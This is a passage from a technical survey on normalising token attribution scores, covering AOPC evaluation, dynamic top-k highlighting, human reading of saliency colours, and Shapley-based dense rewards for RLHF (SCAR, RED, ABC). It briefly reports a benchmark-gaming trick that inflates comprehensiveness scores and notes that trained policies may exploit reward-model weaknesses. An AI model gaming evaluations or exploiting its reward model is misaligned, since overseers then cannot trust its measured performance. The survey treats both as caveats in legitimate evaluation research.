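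Many studies compute AOPC from only a few of the possible steps. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and points out that scores aren't comparable across datasets if each uses a different number of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) removes one to five tokens from short contexts and 1% to 5% of the tokens from long ones. Removing three tokens from a ten-token text removes 30% of it, while long contexts never lose more than 5%, so the two sets of scores can reflect the removal of different shares of the text.

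*DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents with both text and images, removes the same percentage of each document's features at every step. This gives every document the same number of steps, but not the same range of possible scores. The two additive models in Edin and colleagues' example also had the same number of steps.

Researchers still use AOPC to compare models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses it to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects explanations. Removing layers may also change the range of AOPC scores the model can attain, so a difference in AOPC doesn't by itself show that the explanations became more or less faithful.

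A model can also have a high score without having better explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a step that detects whether the input is a full text or a shortened one and adjusts the prediction accordingly. On a set of medical articles, comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.66 for LIME and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random explanations, while the classifier's F1 score on full texts stayed at 58.2%. Finding the limits of AOPC would not solve this, because the manipulated predictions also affect the limits.

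### How many tokens to highlight

Explanations for readers usually highlight only the top k tokens. A fixed attribution threshold, such as 0.1, selects fewer tokens in longer sentences if attributions shrink with length. A fixed k can instead highlight one token and leave out another with almost the same attribution.

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) chooses k, the number of tokens to highlight, separately for each sentence. It highlights each token whose attribution is higher than both neighbours' and above the sentence average. Dividing all the attributions in a sentence by the same positive number doesn't change which tokens meet these conditions, so this method avoids the choice between L1, L2 and similar rules.

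They tested six attribution methods on a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. To measure agreement, they calculated the share of methods that selected each token, then averaged these shares over all tokens selected by at least one method. For example, if one of two methods selects tokens A and B and the other selects B and C, the shares are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the agreement is 0.67.

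Choosing k for each sentence mainly helped gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The table shows the gain in their agreement with the other methods, added up over those methods:

| Fixed k used for comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The new rule did not improve agreement over a fixed k above 5. Agreement tends to rise as k approaches the length of the sentence, and the rule selected an average of 7.3 tokens for Integrated Gradients. Much of its gain over small values of k could therefore come from highlighting more tokens.

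The average k for PartitionSHAP was 4.5, close to the 4 tokens that people highlighted on average, so the rule may still be useful when nobody knows how many tokens to show. But two neighbouring words can't both be peaks, so the rule would highlight at most one word in "not good". Agreement between methods also isn't evidence of faithfulness, because several methods can make the same mistake.

### What readers see in the highlighting

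Even a suitable normalisation can mislead if readers misjudge the highlighting. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 150 short review sentences to 50 people, with the words highlighted in random shades of red. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings. For a given shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. A word's rating also depended on how its shade ranked within the sentence, so people were partly comparing words with each other instead of judging each colour on its own.

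Two further studies checked these effects:

| Study | Participants | Ratings | Word length | Sentence length | Rank within the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews, random shades | 50 | 7,500 | Effect | Effect | Effect |
| German fact-checking, random shades | 25 | 3,750 | Effect | Effect | No clear effect |
| English reviews, Integrated Gradients | 60 | 9,000 | Effect | No clear effect | Effect |

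The effect of sentence length could add to that of normalisation. If colours show L1 shares on a fixed scale, words in longer sentences tend to be coloured paler, and readers may also rate the same colour lower in a long sentence than in a short one. The English sentences had no more than about 11 words, so the studies don't show how large this effect would be in a paragraph.

In the third study, Schuff and colleagues compared three ways of showing the scores, including bar charts. Bars removed the effect of word length, probably because longer words didn't have a larger coloured area, but did not remove the effect of rank within the sentence. Adjusting the colours to offset the predicted errors removed a drift in the ratings over the session, but created a different distortion for word length.

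### Tests that could separate the rules

A useful test has to compare tokens from different sentences, since that is where the divisors differ. One option is to check whether the weights predict differences in the measured effects of removing words. Suppose, in an invented additive score, that word x is worth 0.3 in a three-word text and word y is worth 0.4 in a ten-word text, while every other word is worth 0.1. Removing each word in turn then gives three possible measurements:

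| Measurement | x | y | Rule that predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score | 0.30 | 0.40 | No rescaling |
| Fall as a share of all the falls in the text | 0.60 | 0.31 | L1 |
| Fall as a multiple of the text's average fall | 1.8 | 3.1 | Mean normalisation |

Each normalisation rule passes the test that measures the same quantity it does, so the analyst has to decide what "more important" means before running the test, as Shanklin and colleagues argue for faithfulness in general. L2 normalisation gives scores of 0.90 for x and 0.80 for y, and it is hard to think of a practical question one could answer with these numbers.

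Real scores aren't additive, so removing one word can leave the score unchanged even if the word's Shapley value is large, as in the review with both "superb" and "brilliant". Edin and colleagues raise the same objection to sensitivity-n, a test that requires the attributions of any n tokens to add up to the change in score when those tokens are removed. For Shapley values, a fairer test would average the effects of adding a word to many new coalitions, with each coalition weighted by its size as in the Shapley formula.

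The comparison of rules for predicting a model's test loss came closest to this, but its players were training languages instead of tokens, and its formula favoured weights that are never zero.

One can also plant a word with a known effect in texts of different lengths. The injected-word test for TokenSHAP planted random words whose effects were unknown, and the consistency test on grammatical edits compared attributions only with other attributions. The repeated-word experiment with BERT and GPT-2 used a word with a known weight in the training data, but the models hadn't learned to add up such weights, so the weight didn't match the word's effect in the models.

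Testing a normalisation rule by planting a word in texts of different lengths requires a model whose calculation is known. If the model is a small program that adds 0.5 whenever the word appears, a rule that measures the word's effect should give it the same weight at any length. If the program instead averages over all the words, the word's effect changes with length, and a rule that kept the weight constant would hide that change. Nobody appears to have published this test for several normalisation rules side by side.

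A third option is to add neutral text and see whether the weights stay the same. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) includes a general version of this test for machine-learning models, which requires that changing features with near-zero attributions should not meaningfully change the predictions or explanations. For text, the analyst would first have to check that the added words change neither the sentence score nor the measured effect of the important word. Otherwise, a change in the weight could be correct.

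As the earlier examples showed, neutral tokens raise mean-normalised weights, but they lower L1 weights only if the estimates are noisy. Running the test with both exact and sampled Shapley values would therefore help separate the effect of the normalisation rule from that of the noise.

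## What changes when token scores are used as training rewards?

Developers can also use attributions to train a model, and then the divisor affects what the model learns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes a response, a reward model rates it, and a training algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely. The model in training is the *policy*, a rule for choosing the next token from the text so far. The *reward* is the number the algorithm tries to increase. A *KL penalty* keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training, so that it doesn't drift into strange text that the reward model overrates. The reward for token t is:

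Rₜ = −β × log[ π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ) ] + (r(x, y) at the last token, 0 at all others)

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities the policy and the reference model give to token yₜ, β sets the strength of the penalty, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x.

A single reward at the end of a response gives little information about which tokens contributed to it. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse and answers with "Yes" and a full sentence. The response scores 0.8, and the end-of-text token receives all of it, although "Yes" matters most.

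PPO, the main algorithm in these studies, passes the final reward back to earlier tokens. A second network, the critic, helps by learning to predict the reward still to come. Before the critic has learned anything, the final reward reaches a token k positions earlier with a weight of 0.95ᵏ under Li and colleagues' settings. The weight is 0.60 at 10 positions, 0.08 at 50 and 0.00004 at 200, so the start of a long response gets almost no useful signal early in training.

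### How SCAR turns Shapley values into rewards

*SCAR* (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards) spreads the final reward over the response:

1. Split the response into units, which are the players. These are tokens in very short responses, grammatical phrases in medium ones and sentences in long ones.
2. Score partial responses by keeping some units in their original order, filling the other positions with empty spaces, and running the reward model on the result. The score with no units is set to 0.
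3. Estimate each unit's Shapley value, using Owen values to save calls.
4. Pay each unit's value as a reward at its last token.
5. Mix these rewards with the ordinary final reward:

Rₜ(α) = KL term + α × (Shapley reward at t) + (1 − α) × (final reward, at the last token only)

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting α = 1 replaces the final reward completely with the Shapley rewards. The experiments used α = 1 for summaries and α = 0.8 for the other tasks.

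In one example, the prompt "While some scenes were" led to a continuation that called the film's story "deeply powerful and moving" and received a total reward of 10. "Moving" got 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, while "disturbing to sit through" got negative rewards. An earlier method called Attention Based Credit (ABC), from *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), divides the total reward in proportion to the reward model's attention weights. These weights can't be negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total.

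*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis proposal by one of SCAR's developers, says that earlier methods gave inaccurate rewards because they scored partial texts unlike those the reward model was trained on, and that SCAR solves this. But SCAR also scores partial texts, with gaps in them, and the SCAR paper lists this as a limitation, especially for mathematics, where a rule may check only the final answer. *SSVPO*, a later method for mathematical reasoning, uses whole reasoning steps as players.

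### Why the best policy stays the same

SCAR's policy-invariance theorem states that a policy is optimal under the new rewards exactly when it is optimal under the original ones. By efficiency, the Shapley rewards for a response add up to r(x, y), so the mixture adds up to αr + (1 − α)r = r. The KL penalties don't change either, so the total reward for each response stays the same, and so does the average total reward for each policy.

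The proof requires that early and late rewards count equally. With a discount on later rewards, giving part of the reward earlier would make that part count for more.

The unit rewards must also add up to exactly r(x, y), so SCAR sets the score of the empty response to 0. A real reward model may give a blank response some other score b. Replacing b with 0 keeps the total at r(x, y) but adds b/N to each of the N units' values, so even a unit with no effect gets a reward. SHAP software normally keeps b, so the values add up to r − b. If the blank response has as many positions as the original, b can vary with length, as it did for the fully masked film reviews. Training on r − b could then favour some lengths over others.

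Dividing a group's value incorrectly can also stop the theorem from applying. Zhang's printed formula for the Owen value gives every member of a group the value of the whole group. In the invented example "not very good", with "not very" as a group, "not" and "very" would each get −0.65 and "good" would get 0.35, for a total of −0.95 instead of −0.3. The error is probably only in the printed formula, since the accompanying text describes dividing the value within each group.

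*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) trains with token rewards from SHAP and LIME and claims a similar guarantee for additive attribution methods. The argument above supports this claim for SHAP, whose values add up to the change in the score. LIME fits an approximation, so its values may not add up to that change.

### What SCAR's experiments found

The SCAR team compared four ways of paying the reward, all with PPO, and averaged the final scores over five runs:

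| Task | Policy | Response limit in tokens | Final reward only | Even split | ABC | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 16–24 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia-1B | 53 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | OpenLLaMA-7B | 8–256 | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

All four methods give a response the same total reward, so in theory they have the same best policy. The differences in their results therefore reflect how well training worked rather than different objectives. On helpful answers, an even split and ABC did worse than the final reward alone, so giving rewards earlier doesn't always help. Three of the twelve results have a reported spread of 0.00, which is surprisingly small for five training runs, so the true variation may be larger.

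A high reward can also mean that the policy exploits weaknesses in the reward model, which agreed with only about 74% of human choices between summaries. As a check, other language models compared about 1,000 pairs each of summaries and helpful answers, but the paper reports no such check for the film reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training in 61.2% of comparisons, and to ABC's in 60.3%. GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's helpful answers in 56.3% and 54.9% of comparisons, respectively. Chance would rarely produce more than 53%, so the advantage is probably real but modest.

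Using phrases instead of tokens as players reduced the compute needed for 1,000 training steps on summaries from 48 GPU hours to 7, with similar rewards. This comparison used a single run of each.

### RED credits tokens in reading order

Li and colleagues use the same reward model in a simpler way. RED pays each token the change in the score when that token joins the text before it:

r̃ₜ = R(x, y₁…yₜ) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

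The reward model can produce a score at every position in one pass, so RED needs almost no extra computation. When the token rewards are summed, the intermediate scores cancel, as in permutation sampling, and the total is R(x, y) − R(x, no response).

This is a token's marginal effect in one order of arrival, while the Shapley value averages over all orders. For "not very good", RED corresponds to the first of the six orders:

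| Method | "not" | "very" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Shapley value | −0.733 | 0.067 | 0.367 | −0.3 |

RED and SCAR divide the same total among a response's tokens if they use the same score for the empty response. They don't, because RED subtracts the reward model's score for the prompt alone, while SCAR sets the empty score to 0. This difference depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the total for every response to that prompt by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

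There is a good case for scoring tokens in reading order during training, because the policy chose them in that order. It chose "good" after "not very", and never had to choose "not" with "good" already in place. Shapley values use many orders of the second kind, which help describe the finished text but don't match the policy's choices. However, RED, which uses reading order, can give a token little credit if its importance becomes clear only later. It gives "not" just −0.2, although adding "not" to "very good" lowers the score by 1.3.

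RED's reward is the change in a function of the text so far, a form called potential-based shaping. SCAR's proof cites this theory, but SCAR's rewards do not have this form, because a unit's Shapley value also depends on the text after it. The theorem instead depends on the equal totals. Li and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves every policy update unchanged when the critic is perfect, so RED's benefit with PPO must come from helping an imperfect critic.

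They tested RED on questions from the Nectar dataset and on Reddit summaries. The table shows average reward scores, which are comparable only within a row:

| Task and base model | PPO | PPO with ABC | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.155 | not tested | 4.504 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
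| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.623 | not tested | 1.668 |

RED improves the result in every row, though one gain is tiny. ABC does worse than plain PPO on summaries here but much better in SCAR's test, so its effect seems to depend on the models and code. Neither paper compares RED with SCAR. In a test that combined helpfulness and safety, using RED with another algorithm, RLOO, raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44% to 37%.

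Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total unchanged. RED still beat ordinary PPO, even when the noise was as large as the variation in the rewards themselves. Better training is therefore weak evidence that the individual attributions are accurate.

They also spread the prompt's initial score evenly over the response, which restored the original total. The reward on the first row of the table fell from 3.475 to 2.772. The best policy is the same in theory, but the theorem doesn't cover how close a real training run will get to it.

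### How normalisation changes the objective

The effect of a divisor follows from a formula for the best policy that Li and colleagues use:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an analyst divides every attribution in response y by d(y), the total reward becomes r(x, y) / d(y), and the best policy changes unless d(y) is the same for all responses or the change happens to cancel. Here are three invented responses to one prompt, with an empty score of 0:

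| Rule | Total for A: (2, 2, 1) | Total for B: (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | Total for C: (5, −1) | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | A |
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | A and B |
| Signed sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | all equal |
| Mean normalisation | 3 | 5 | 2 | B |
| Division by number of tokens | 1.67 | 0.1 | 2 | C |

L1 normalisation gives a barely useful response the same total reward as an excellent one if neither has a token with a negative score. Signed-sum normalisation gives every response a total reward of 1, so only the KL penalty differs between policies, and the best policy is the reference model. Mean normalisation discards signs and makes the total equal to the number of tokens, so training would reward only length. Dividing by the number of tokens favours short responses when rewards are positive and long ones when they are negative. These effects follow from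 the formulas, and neither SCAR nor RED tests them.

Dividing all responses' scores by the same positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged if the developer also divides the penalty weight β by it, because r/β stays the same. Suppose β is 0.2 and two responses, equally likely under the reference model, score 5.0 and 4.8. The best policy makes the first 2.7 times as likely as the second. Dividing the scores by 10 without changing β reduces this ratio to 1.1, because the penalty becomes ten times as strong relative to the reward. Changing β to 0.02 restores the ratio to 2.7.

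GRPO, another training algorithm, subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation. Responses to the same prompt share a divisor, so their rewards stay in the same order. But a prompt whose rewards differ by 0.01 can get as much weight as one whose rewards differ by 1, and the balance between the reward and the KL penalty varies from prompt to prompt.

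### What is known about response length

GRPO also divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length. If two responses are equally bad, each token in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the correction that each token in a 100-token response gets.

Length matters differently in *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026), where the players are several suggestions within one response, and the response's reward is that of its best suggestion. For suggestions rated 5, 4 and 3, the Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Ai and colleagues multiply these by the number of suggestions to get 7.5, 4.5 and 3, then give every token the score of its suggestion. They prove that the total training signal matches GRPO's if all suggestions have equal length. If the best one has 20 tokens and the others have 10 each, the average score per token is 5.6 instead of the response's reward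 of 5, so the totals no longer match.

The SCAR paper gives limits on output length but not the lengths that the trained policies produced. These limits make it unlikely that longer film reviews or summaries explain the gains, but helpful answers could range from 8 to 256 tokens. The paper compared those answers using AlpacaEval, a method designed to reduce judges' bias towards long answers.

RED's results cover rewards, preferences, coherence and diversity, but not length. In one published example, a user asks who the first king of Belgium was. The PPO model wrongly denies that Belgium has its own king. The RED model's answer is about twice as long and correctly names Leopold I, but falsely adds that he led the Allied forces in the Hundred Days of 1815.
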